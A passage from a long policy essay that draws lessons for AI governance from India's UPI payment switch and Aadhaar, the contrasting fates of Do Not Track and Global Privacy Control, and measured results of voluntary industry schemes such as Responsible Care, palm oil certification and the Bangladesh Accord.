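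NPCI can enforce the limit by making an app that reaches 30% stop signing up new users, while existing users can continue to use it. It has so far chosen not to apply this rule to the two leading apps, and in late 2026 it was reportedly considering a third extension. The merchant fee is part of the reason. Smaller apps were expected to spend their share of the fee on winning customers, but the big apps would collect fees too (CIOL, *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty*, 2026).

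PhonePe disputes the need for a limit. Its co-founder Rahul Chari calls systemic risk "a solved engineering problem", since a customer whose app fails can pay with another. Nigam adds that rivals can still win about 600 million potential users. Chari's point is reasonable for people who have two apps and know how to use both, but a shopper with one app and no cash still can't pay. The two leaders' combined share fell from 85.1% to 77% in two years without enforcement, so competition is partly reducing their dominance, and a rule that NPCI keeps postponing does little more than encourage that competition.

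The switch is a greater point of concentration than either app, because no app can bypass it. UPI suffered several nationwide disruptions in March and April 2025, including one that lasted for hours on 12 April, and users could not avoid them by changing apps. Having a single switch makes it easy to apply a rule across the whole system, but it also means that one fault can stop payments nationwide.

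### Correct payments that are still frauds

Adoption does not show that UPI is safe. India's finance ministry told Parliament in November 2024 that UPI fraud had risen from about 725,000 cases worth Rs 5.7 billion in the year ending March 2023 to 1.34 million cases worth Rs 10.9 billion the next year. UPI handled some 131 billion payments in the second year, so there was roughly one reported case per 100,000 payments. That rate is low, but it rose, because cases grew by 85% while payments grew by a little over half. These figures exclude fraud that victims never reported.

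In many of these frauds, a caller pretends to be from a bank or a courier company and persuades the victim to approve a payment. The technology still works as designed. The victim enters the right PIN, the bank debits the right amount and the money goes to the account the victim approved, so the payment is correct by the system's own definition.

NPCI can still make such tricks harder. In October 2025 it ended the feature that let one person send another a request for money, because fraudsters used it to get people to approve payments they thought they were receiving. An advantage of central control is that NPCI could do this for every app at once. But fraudsters can move to other methods. Stronger safeguards against fraud are among the priorities of the RBI's plan for payments up to 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *RBI Report Reveals UPI Dominates Indias Digital Payment Landscape*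 (2026).

### Aadhaar and the people it turned away

A system that enforces a rule automatically also enforces it against people whom the rule should not exclude. The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, where the state government began to require fingerprint checks for subsidised food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change in a randomised experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries. The checks alone did not reduce the amount of food that failed to reach the people entitled to it. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number received 10% less.

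The state later used the records from the checks to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Leakage then fell substantially, but so did people's benefits. Policy, technology and adoption were all present, yet some of the poorest users were worse off. A measure of success therefore has to include wrongful refusals, which a count of completed transactions leaves out.

Privacy is the other long-running complaint. In 2018 a reporter for the newspaper The Tribune paid Rs 500 for a login that displayed the names and addresses of Aadhaar holders. The authority in charge replied that the biometric data remained secure. Later that year, after Aadhaar had spread, the Supreme Court upheld its use for welfare but struck down a provision that had let private companies use it to verify people under a contract. The system's design had not included this limit.

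### From payments to AI

In July 2025, India's IT ministry set up a committee led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran to draft the country's approach to governing AI. Its *India AI Governance Guidelines* appeared that November. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime cover many harms. It wanted regulators to enforce those laws, the government to fill specific gaps, and companies to adopt further safeguards voluntarily. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal.

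Ravindran's committee describes the techno-legal approach as a way to enforce regulatory principles automatically, much as UPI blocks a payment without a PIN. It recommends techno-legal tools only in support of a clear legal aim, and expects them to work best after testing.

The committee's most developed example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a system for sharing personal data that began in finance. DEPA records a person's permission in a consent token, which software can check before it releases the data. If DEPA were applied to AI training, an auditor could see whether a developer had permission to use somebody's records. The committee acknowledges that privacy tools can make a model perform worse on some tests, and that DEPA does little to govern what the model does after training. It therefore also wants audits for bias, explanations of how systems work,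 and specific rules for sensitive uses.

In January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser followed with a white paper on the techno-legal framework. DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026), from the Data Security Council of India, describes technical controls across the whole life of an AI system. They include privacy-enhancing technologies and "AI firewalls", which are filters on what goes into and comes out of a model. Combined with the committee's proposals and arranged by the stage at which they would act, the main controls are these:

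| Stage | Proposed controls | Legal force proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training | Consent tokens, privacy-enhancing tools, datasets that represent India's population | Existing data law applies; the added tools are voluntary |
| Testing | Checks for bias and safety, supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes | Voluntary; sandbox participants get some legal immunity and must publish details of their tests |
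| Use | AI firewalls, human review of critical decisions, automatic circuit breakers where people are too slow | Mostly voluntary; the committee wants required human oversight in sensitive sectors |
| After release | Audit trails, complaint channels, a national database of AI incidents | The committee wants mandatory complaint channels; companies report incidents without threat of penalty |

To encourage adoption, the committee suggests rewarding companies with access to sandboxes, public certification, technical help and venture capital. It expects that some voluntary measures may become compulsory as the industry matures.

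### Who decides, and what exists

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it, and its members would include ministries, regulators and government advisers. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. India's AI Safety Institute, which the committee describes as recently established, would test systems, draft standards and advise companies, while regulators such as the RBI would enforce rules in their own sectors.

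The proposed Governance Group has no seats for companies or civil society. An earlier draft drew more than 2,500 public submissions, and the drafting committee included a lawyer and the co-founder of a technology think tank as well as officials. Outside parties were seriously consulted, but they could not block the text.

The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer from the week of the AI summit in New Delhi, separates what existed in February 2026 from what the committee had recommended. By then, India offered more than 38,000 specialised AI processors at subsidised prices, with a target of 100,000, and its public data platform had grown from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to over 9,500. The government had also amended its internet rules to cover synthetic media.

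The Governance Group, the expert committee, the Indian risk framework and the incident database were still recommendations, as was giving the Safety Institute adequate resources. The action plan puts common standards and a working incident database in the medium term, without naming a year. India had built much of what companies need to develop and use AI before most of what regulators need to check it. In late 2026, UPI was a working system with ten years of data, while the techno-legal approach to general-purpose AI was largely a design.

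### Voluntary rules and automatic ones

The easiest criticism of India's plan is that it relies on voluntary standards, while UPI's rules are binding. A bank cannot skip the PIN check, and an app that breaks NPCI's rules can lose its connection. An AI company that ignores a voluntary testing standard loses at most a certificate and some goodwill. The committee replies that heavy rules could hold back a young industry, and that voluntary schemes can adapt quickly and will supply evidence for binding rules later. It also lists substitutes for legal penalties, including transparency reports, parliamentary hearings and competitors who report violations.

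That reply is fair for low-risk uses, where mistakes do little harm and the rules can be improved afterwards. It is weaker for hospitals and banks, where the committee itself wants additional safeguards. Firmer rules are supposed to wait for proof of harm, but someone has to collect that proof. India could wait years for it, because incident reporting is optional and the national database has not been built.

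Another objection is that automatic enforcement can make mistakes harder to contest, as in Jharkhand. Ravindran's committee proposes complaint channels in several languages and letting humans override a system's decisions, which would help somebody wrongly refused a benefit. But a family that has lost its grain ration needs the correction that month, so the speed of the remedy matters as much as its existence. The committee also acknowledges that tools for tracing AI-made content could threaten citizens' privacy and that malicious users may get around them.

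The IT ministry also has a conflict of interest because it is responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. The plan limits this conflict by giving most enforcement to sector regulators. UPI's example suggests that such a conflict can still persist, because NPCI wants payments to grow while its own market-share limit would require the two most popular apps to turn new users away.

### Where the comparison works

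A payment is correct if the right amount moves from one account to another with the owner's permission, and software can check each part. Most of what a general-purpose model does has no such definition of correctness. Two doctors may disagree on whether its medical advice was sound, and the same answer can help one patient and endanger another. A filter can block a list of forbidden topics, but it can't reliably detect what a request means, so it will sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones.

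A model's output also doesn't have to pass through a shared network. A developer can run an open model on its own computers, and a person in India can use a model hosted abroad. NPCI can change a rule for more than 750 banks because they all need its network to move money this way. Even once the AI Governance Group exists, it would have no similar network from which to disconnect AI developers or users.

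The comparison works much better for the narrower tasks around a model. Software can check whether a consent token covers a set of medical records, whether a file carries a valid mark of origin, or whether a named official approved a decision to stop a pension. In each case, someone can define the correct result beforehand. Fraud on UPI shows that even these checks prevent only part of the harm, because a person can give valid consent after being deceived.

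India's existing systems could be most useful for controlling AI where AI has to use them. The committee wants to integrate AI with digital public infrastructure. If an AI agent bought train tickets through UPI, for example, NPCI could limit its spending or require its owner's approval above a certain sum, without understanding the agent's model. These controls would not help if the same agent told its owner to stop taking a necessary medicine, because that advice involves no payment.

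## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are browser settings that tell websites their visitor objects to certain uses of personal data. A website that ignores either signal works exactly as before, whereas India's payment switch rejects a request with the wrong PIN. The two signals are almost the same technically, but Do Not Track came out of a large multi-stakeholder process, and hardly any websites acted on it. A small coalition designed Global Privacy Control, and California made honouring it a legal duty. Comparing the two is close to a controlled test of the law's effect, although other things also changed in the years between them.

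### What the browser sends

A page in an online shop usually loads pieces from other companies, such as an advertising network or an analytics service, and the browser sends each company a separate request. A company with pieces on thousands of sites can link these requests into a record of what one person reads and buys. It often does this with a cookie, a small file that holds an identifying number.

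When Do Not Track is on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to its requests. This signals a preference not to be tracked on that request, according to *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. A user who agrees to tracking can send "DNT: 0" instead. Global Privacy Control adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" and has no value that signals consent.

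Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control differ mainly in what a site should do after receiving the signal. W3C's Do Not Track specification gives a site a standard way to describe its own tracking and name any set of rules it claims to follow, but sets no rules for how the site must treat the visitor's data. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), a companion W3C document, contains one set of rules that sites could choose to adopt. A business covered by California's privacy law that receives a Global Privacy Control signal must stop selling the visitor's personal information and stop sharing it for advertising based on activity across different sites. The business may still keep a record of what the visitor bought from it.

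### A working group with everyone in it

In 2007 ten consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, for a national Do Not Track list modelled on the one for unwanted telephone calls. Advertisers would have had to register the internet domains they used for tracking, so that users could block them. In 2010 the FTC's chairman called for an industry-led scheme. Browser makers began to add a Do Not Track setting within months, and in 2011 W3C set up its Tracking Protection Working Group to agree on a standard.

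*The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) gives the fullest account of the group, drawing on interviews with participants. By March 2014 the group listed 99 participants from 42 organisations, including browser makers, advertising associations, data companies and privacy advocates, plus seven invited experts. A large company paid more than $68,000 in fees to take part, and a large charity or a small company paid $7,900. Invited experts paid nothing, but advocates volunteered their time while companies paid lawyers and lobbyists to attend.

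Participants disagreed about who benefited from this arrangement. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who was an invited expert, believed that advertising groups had brought in as many people as possible to make it very hard to reach an agreement they didn't want. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an umbrella body for the industry's self-regulation, attended alongside its member associations and some of their member companies. Some industry participants complained that a few multinationals dominated because smaller firms could not afford the fees and travel.

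W3C's working groups decide by consensus, which does not require unanimity, but the Do Not Track group never settled how much agreement was enough, or from whom. The chairs at first wanted support from three camps: companies that tracked users, browser makers and user advocates. Later the group took some decisions by online votes. Tene and Hughes also found that the chairs lacked the authority to settle a dispute against participants' wishes, so anyone could reopen a question the group had discussed for years.

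### What "tracking" meant

The main disagreement was over whether companies should stop collecting data on people's browsing or only stop using it in certain ways. At the workshop that led to the group, participants hummed to show which of three definitions they preferred as a starting point, and they split fairly evenly among all tracking, tracking for targeted advertising, and something in between.

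Part of the dispute was about hashing, which replaces an identifier with a scrambled code. Yahoo representative Shane Wiley argued that hashing separated the data sufficiently from real people. Mayer and the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten replied that data remained personal as long as someone could link it back to a person. A simple hash always turns the same identifier into the same code, so a company can keep adding to one person's record without knowing that person's name.

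W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), written by the group's co-chairs, describes an attempt at compromise in February 2013. Companies might keep only the name of a newspaper's site, for example, and not the address of the story someone had read. Advertising representatives said they needed the full addresses for other purposes, possibly for years for security, one year to prove that an advertisement had appeared, and up to seven years for accounting. Consumer advocates concluded that the compromise would barely reduce long-term storage. Some of these needs were flexible, since the body that expected a year's proof of delivery told the group it had waived the requirement when companies asked on privacy grounds.

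### On by default

An agreement looked close in February 2012. At a White House event, the major browser makers agreed to build in a Do Not Track setting, and the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) promised to make browser signals part of its opt-out scheme within nine months. At the end of May, Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would turn Do Not Track on by default. The W3C working group agreed in June that browsers should not send the signal by default, but Microsoft confirmed its plan in August.

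Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed saw Microsoft's decision as a disaster for the negotiations. Advertisers had been willing to discuss an opt-out because they expected few people to use it. Versions of Internet Explorer held more than half the desktop market, so turning Do Not Track on by default there could eventually have opted out a large part of the audience.

W3C defended the ban on defaults by arguing that a site will treat the signal as a person's wish only if it believes the person chose it. That is a reasonable argument about a voluntary request, but a site cannot tell from "DNT: 1" whether the user or the manufacturer switched it on. Computerworld's *W3C rejects ad industry attempt hijack do not track specs* reports that Yahoo and others announced they would ignore Internet Explorer 10's signals. This meant also ignoring users who had deliberately chosen the setting.

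### The departures of 2013

By the summer of 2013 the group had two competing drafts. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the DAA's proposal would have limited how long companies could keep the exact web addresses people visited, but let them continue to collect and use presumed interests such as "interested in travel". In July the co-chairs, Matthias Schunter of Intel and the law professor Peter Swire, rejected it because they judged that it would not significantly change existing practice. They chose a draft from June as the basis for further work.

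Both sides objected to the June draft, and Mayer collected their objections in his resignation letter, *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013). Advertising bodies predicted that their industry would not adopt it, and two consumer groups called it too weak. Roy Fielding of Adobe, who later co-edited the final specification, complained that the chairs had weighed the objections to the DAA's text but not those to the June draft. Mayer counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails in two years. The group was 18 months behind its original deadline, and he saw no credible timetable for finishing.

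Swire left in August to join a presidential review of intelligence agencies. The DAA withdrew on 17 September. In its withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) objected that the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and accused Swire of discarding W3C's procedures. Swire (2013) answered within hours that the DAA had picked his actions as the most convenient excuse for leaving.

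W3C then asked the remaining members what to do. Of the 43 who responded, 22 wanted to continue in some form and 17 wanted to stop, according to a report republished by Consumer Watchdog. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the leaders' plan lost 26 to 16 and that about 66 members did not vote. Microsoft (2013) was among those that wanted to continue.

### A finished standard that few sites used

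The group did finish its main text, which defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across several contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where the activity took place. A "context" meant the sites and services under the same control. By 2017 the specification had reached the stage where W3C invites companies to implement it, and Schunter hoped it could also help sites manage consent under European privacy law. His 2017 slides, *W3C TPWG Update*, list enforcement as outside the group's scope.

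The group closed on 17 January 2019. W3C explained that too few companies had deployed the standard and that none of the main parties appeared to be planning to. An earlier draft of the explanation, quoted in an email from W3C's Seltzer, referred more bluntly to a lack of members willing to implement it. A few well-known sites honoured the signal for a time, but Twitter, one of the largest, stopped in 2017. No reliable census shows what share of all sites complied.

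W3C had a similar experience with its 2002 standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, which let a browser compare a site's privacy policy with the user's wishes. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of sites posted false policies to get past its cookie blocking.

Tene and Hughes concluded that the participants had nothing to lose by stalling, because no regulation would follow if they failed to agree. Their recommendations included clearer voting rules, stronger chairs and formal rule-making in the background. They wrote in 2014, before the group finished its text, so their assessment explains the delay better than it explains why sites ignored the result.

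### A signal with a law behind it

The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020 and gave residents the right to tell a business to stop selling their personal information. Each business has its own opt-out link, so opting out site by site is tedious. In August 2020 the state attorney general's regulations therefore required businesses that collect data online to treat a browser setting that signals this choice as a valid opt-out.

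That October a coalition led by Ashkan Soltani, a privacy researcher, and Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University, launched Global Privacy Control. The coalition included the browser makers Brave, DuckDuckGo and Mozilla, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The big advertising associations that had negotiated over Do Not Track were not among the founders. The coalition could design its signal to fit an existing duty, so it did not have to persuade the companies that would receive it.

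California's earlier rule for Do Not Track, a 2013 law, was weaker. It required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could ignore the signal as long as it said so.

### Sephora and later cases

The first public penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that Sephora had let other companies install tracking software on its site in return for analytics and advertising services. State law counts an exchange for something of value as a sale, even if no money is paid, but Sephora had told customers that it did not sell their data. Bonta also alleged that Sephora had failed to act on Global Privacy Control and had not corrected the violations within the 30 days the law then allowed. Sephora settled without admitting liability.

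In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle Bonta's allegations that it had kept sending data, including the titles of articles that could suggest a diagnosis, to advertisers after readers opted out. That September the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million to the California Privacy Protection Agency, a regulator that voters had created in 2020. The agency alleged, among other things, that the company had ignored opt-out signals. Its investigation began with a complaint from one customer. That month, officials in California, Colorado and Connecticut also announced a joint search for businesses not honouring Global Privacy Control. Colorado had made universal opt-out signals binding in July 2024 and Connecticut in January 2025.

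For years, however, most people could not send a Global Privacy Control signal without changing browsers or adding an extension, because Chrome, Safari and Edge did not include it. All the major browsers could send Do Not Track, but sites had no duty to obey it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required both browsers and mobile operating systems to offer an opt-out signal. In October 2025 he signed a narrower one, the Opt Me Out Act, which requires browsers to offer an easily found setting from 1 January 2027, though users will still have to switch it on.

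### How many sites comply

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested 40 online retailers for *Mixed Signals* (2025). Its researchers turned on Global Privacy Control, looked at products on the retailers' sites, then checked whether advertisements from the same retailers appeared on other sites. Twelve of the 40 (30%) appeared to have ignored the opt-out. The sample was small, and a retailer could pass the test while still sharing data that did not lead to a visible advertisement.

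Hausladen and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), sending automated browsers to 11,708 sites in several rounds between December 2023 and April 2024. Many sites use short codes to tell their advertising partners whether a visitor has opted out, and they checked whether these codes changed when the browser sent the signal. Roughly 44% of the sites that used the codes had set all of them to "opted out", and the rate hardly changed over the period.

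The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. A code can be wrong even when the retailer shows no targeted advertisements, and a correct code does not prove that the partners obeyed it. Not every failure is illegal, because the Californian law exempts many small businesses. Still, both studies found widespread non-compliance more than a year after the Sephora settlement.

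### Why the results differed

The legal duty is the best-supported explanation, but the size of its effect is unknown because no one has measured compliance with both signals in the same way. For several years, some browsers could send both signals to the same sites. California's regulations covered only Global Privacy Control, because they require the setting to make clear to users that it is meant to opt them out of the sale and sharing of their personal information. Regulators could therefore penalise a retailer for ignoring "Sec-GPC: 1" but not for ignoring "DNT: 1".

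A narrower definition also helped. The legislature had already defined a sale, so the coalition did not have to define tracking. The law also lets a business use its own customers' data, which avoids the dispute over collection that occupied W3C. But the definition cannot be the whole explanation, because W3C's group eventually agreed on a definition of tracking that excluded data used within a single context, and sites still did not adopt the standard.

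The number of designers has a similar weakness as an explanation. A small coalition of organisations that mostly agreed could publish a signal faster than 99 people with opposed interests. But the W3C group also finished its text after the DAA left, and that did not persuade the advertising companies outside the group. Excluding opponents makes a standard easier to produce, but someone still has to get them to follow it.

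Public opinion had shifted by 2020, after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. That shift does not seem to have been enough by itself to make sites honour Do Not Track. Browsers were still sending the signal, but in January 2019, almost a year after the scandal broke, W3C found no sign that sites that had ignored it were starting to honour it. Public opinion probably had more effect through the law. California's legislature passed the 2018 act to avert a ballot initiative, and in 2020 voters approved a measure that extended the act to data sharing for targeted advertising.

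The dispute over defaults also became less damaging once sites had a duty to honor the signal. Brave and DuckDuckGo send Global Privacy Control by default because they assume that people who pick a privacy browser have already made their choice. Colorado's rules accept that reasoning for tools marketed as protecting privacy, but not for a default in an ordinary pre-installed browser. W3C's specification drew nearly the same line, but in 2012 each website could decide which signals counted, and now a regulator does.

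### What the duty left unsolved

Users still cannot see whether a site has obeyed their opt-out signal. Since January 2026 California has required businesses to show visitors that the signal has been processed, but this notice does not prove that a business has stopped sharing their data. Healthline's readers had no practical way to tell that their opt-outs were not working. Checking requires technical tests like those of Hausladen and colleagues, and regulators can investigate only a small fraction of sites.

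The signal also travels only with web requests, so it does not cover most phone apps, and a site can lawfully ignore it for visitors from states without such a rule. A large company that fully complied could still build a detailed profile from what people do on its own services. No study has yet shown whether people who send the signal suffer less fraud, discrimination or embarrassment than those who do not.

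## Multi-stakeholder schemes in other industries

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control suggest that a legal duty matters more than the number of parties who negotiate a rule, but two browser signals are a small sample. Since the 1990s, companies, governments and campaign groups have set up hundreds of joint schemes to protect forests, workers and the public. Researchers have measured the results of some of these schemes, occasionally against a comparison group, which AI governance lacks.

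### Studies of many schemes

After the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, the United Nations kept a register of partnerships in which public bodies, companies and charities promised to help meet the summit's goals. Pattberg, Biermann and colleagues examined 340 of them after more than five years. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report that about 38% had little or no measurable output. Of those that did produce something, 42% were doing work not directly related to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 partnerships (62%) were inactive, had produced nothing or were doing something other than what they had promised.

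Even the remaining 38% had met only a low standard, because a partnership could count as productive without changing anyone's conduct. But the figures are poor evidence that cooperation itself fails. Only 30% of the partnerships seemed to have staff, 23% had an office and 15% had a budget plan, so many of them had hardly begun to cooperate. Companies also do not deserve most of the blame, since international organisations and state agencies led the majority of the partnerships.

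MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 better-established international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, including Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council. Over ten years, researchers at MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and observed meetings. The researchers concluded that the schemes had failed as a way of holding companies to account, though they could still help the parties learn and build trust.

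MSI Integrity could not determine what share of the schemes worked, because most had never collected the evidence. Of the 20 oldest, only five had directly measured in the previous five years how they affected the people they exist to protect. Most schemes required no unannounced inspections, and almost a third had no complaints procedure. Eighteen had the power to discipline members, but only 11 of these published the names of those they had suspended or expelled. Of the schemes that disclosed their board members, 13% included affected people on the board, and none gave them a majority.

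A scheme may have an effect even if it hasn't measured it. MSI Integrity also judges the schemes by a demanding standard and wants workers and communities to own and govern companies. But its counts of missing procedures don't depend on that view, and anyone can check them.

Whether a scheme seems effective can also depend on which harm is examined. Pattberg and Widerberg call the Forest Stewardship Council highly effective, although it is one of MSI Integrity's 40 schemes. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared logging areas in Indonesian Borneo with and without the Council's certification. It estimated that certification cut deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and made air pollution 31% less common. Fires did not change significantly, and the number or size of gaps inside the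 forest increased. These results do not show whether a mistreated logger could get compensation, which is the kind of question MSI Integrity asked.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands, and industry polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Responsible Care was industry self-regulation, since the companies wrote the rules, but it is a well-studied case of cooperation without penalties.

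Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but let each company set its own targets. One code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. The industry association could expel members but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

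King and Lenox compared members with non-members at 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that factories must report by law to the Environmental Protection Agency, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business.

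The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier for their line of business than those that stayed out, and they then reduced their relative emissions more slowly. Since members may have differed in ways the data missed, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. Members still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990; membership in the sample grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore good evidence against a benefit from membership but only weak evidence of harm. Later research on individual plants also found no benefit, and in some versions of that analysis, air pollution from members' plants became 7–9% more intense relative to that of other plants.

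Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same decade. Without the comparison group, the association could in good faith have presented this fall as proof of success. Most of the faster improvement after 1990 came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

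The result was probably poor because membership protected a company's reputation while demanding little of it. Careful and careless companies could display the same logo, and outsiders could not easily tell them apart. King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

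The chemical association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has since added outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so it doesn't show whether the audits corrected the original weakness.

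### Palm oil and the missing forest

Growers, traders, consumer-goods companies, banks and campaign groups run the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil together. It has had outside auditors from the start, and a grower that breaks its rules can lose its certificate. Under those rules, plantings since November 2005 may not replace primary forest or land of high conservation value. In 2013, companies and campaigners negotiating the standard compromised on rules that still let growers clear some logged or degraded forest and did not fully ban planting on peat. Peat is a carbon-rich soil that releases greenhouse gases when growers drain it.

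Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, used satellite data to follow 2,331 plantations, 163 of them certified, from 2001 to 2015. Certified plantations were much older, and in 2000 forest covered only 12% of their land, against 36% of the land in uncertified plantations. To make a fair comparison, the researchers matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones and compared how deforestation changed in each group after certification began. Certified plantations lost 6.6% of their remaining forest a year, a third less than the estimated 9.8% they would have lost without certification.

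This large effect applied to very little forest. Certification had saved about 21 square kilometres of forest by 2015. Indonesian oil palm plantations lost almost 24,000 square kilometres between 2000 and 2015, although the first of them were certified only in 2009. In 2015, certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest remaining in the country's oil palm plantations.

This is because growers with little forest left had the most reason to join. A company that cleared its land in the 1990s gives up almost nothing by promising to stop clearing, while one with a large forest gives up land it could plant. By 2015, certified plantations had lost 84% of the forest they had in 2000, and about 97% of that clearing happened before they began certification. Carlson and colleagues add that the rules may have encouraged some companies to clear forest early, before a new planting procedure took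 effect in 2010.

The researchers found no effect on the loss of peatland forest. Fires were somewhat less frequent after certification, but the trends in the two groups had differed beforehand, so the researchers did not credit certification with the change. The main result was strong in Borneo but not statistically significant in Sumatra, and it disappeared when they used a looser definition that counted more open woodland as forest.

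Growers can also move their clearing elsewhere. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* cites evidence that additional clearing outside Indonesia's official forest estate offset the gains from certification. The paper itself studies later company pledges to stop deforestation. It finds high compliance but no "additionality", which means no reduction in deforestation beyond what would have happened anyway.

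### The Bangladesh Accord

Before 2013, clothing brands relied mainly on voluntary audits to check conditions in their suppliers' factories. An auditor visited, compared the factory with a code of conduct and gave the brand a report that workers usually never saw. In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that had been certified a few weeks earlier under the standard of Social Accountability International, another of MSI Integrity's 40 schemes. Auditors had also visited factories in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, but had not assessed its structure. The building collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

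Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually covered more than 1,600 factories and about two million workers. Unlike the earlier audits, it was a contract that unions could enforce against the brands:

1. Engineers working for the Accord inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural dangers, and the Accord published their reports.
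2. The factory received a deadline for each repair, and the brands buying from it had to make sure that it could afford the work.
3. If the factory refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
4. A union that thought a brand had not done its part could complain to a committee on which brands and unions had equal votes, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.
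5. Either side could take the dispute to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision.

Unions began arbitration against two brands in 2016. Both cases ended in settlements, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs. By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the dangers found in the initial inspections. This is better evidence than a count of audits, because a new fire door or a reinforced column makes a building safer whatever its managers think. The Accord still missed some dangers. Its engineers did not inspect boilers in 2017, when one exploded at an Accord factory and killed 13 people.

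Arbitration was probably not the only reason the repairs got done. A group of mostly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, rejected the Accord and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance did not give unions an equal say or a comparable right to take brands to arbitration, yet it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Each group calculated its own figure for a different set of factories, so the gap between the Accord's 85% and the Alliance's 93% is not good evidence that the Alliance did better. But the Alliance's result makes it hard to argue that the repairs required a legally binding contract.

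Under both the Accord and the Alliance, a factory could lose its main customers. Repairs were much slower in factories that supplied neither group and fell under the government's programme, although those factories were often smaller and poorer. The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised experiment in 84 factories that supplied Alliance members. When the brands enforced a Bangladeshi law on safety committees, factories complied more often and some measures of safety improved slightly. The contract may have mattered most for keeping the brands committed after public attention moved on, but this is hard to test because the Alliance closed after five years.

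### Shared flight data

In 1996 two crashes of American airliners killed 340 people. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and regulators and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers.

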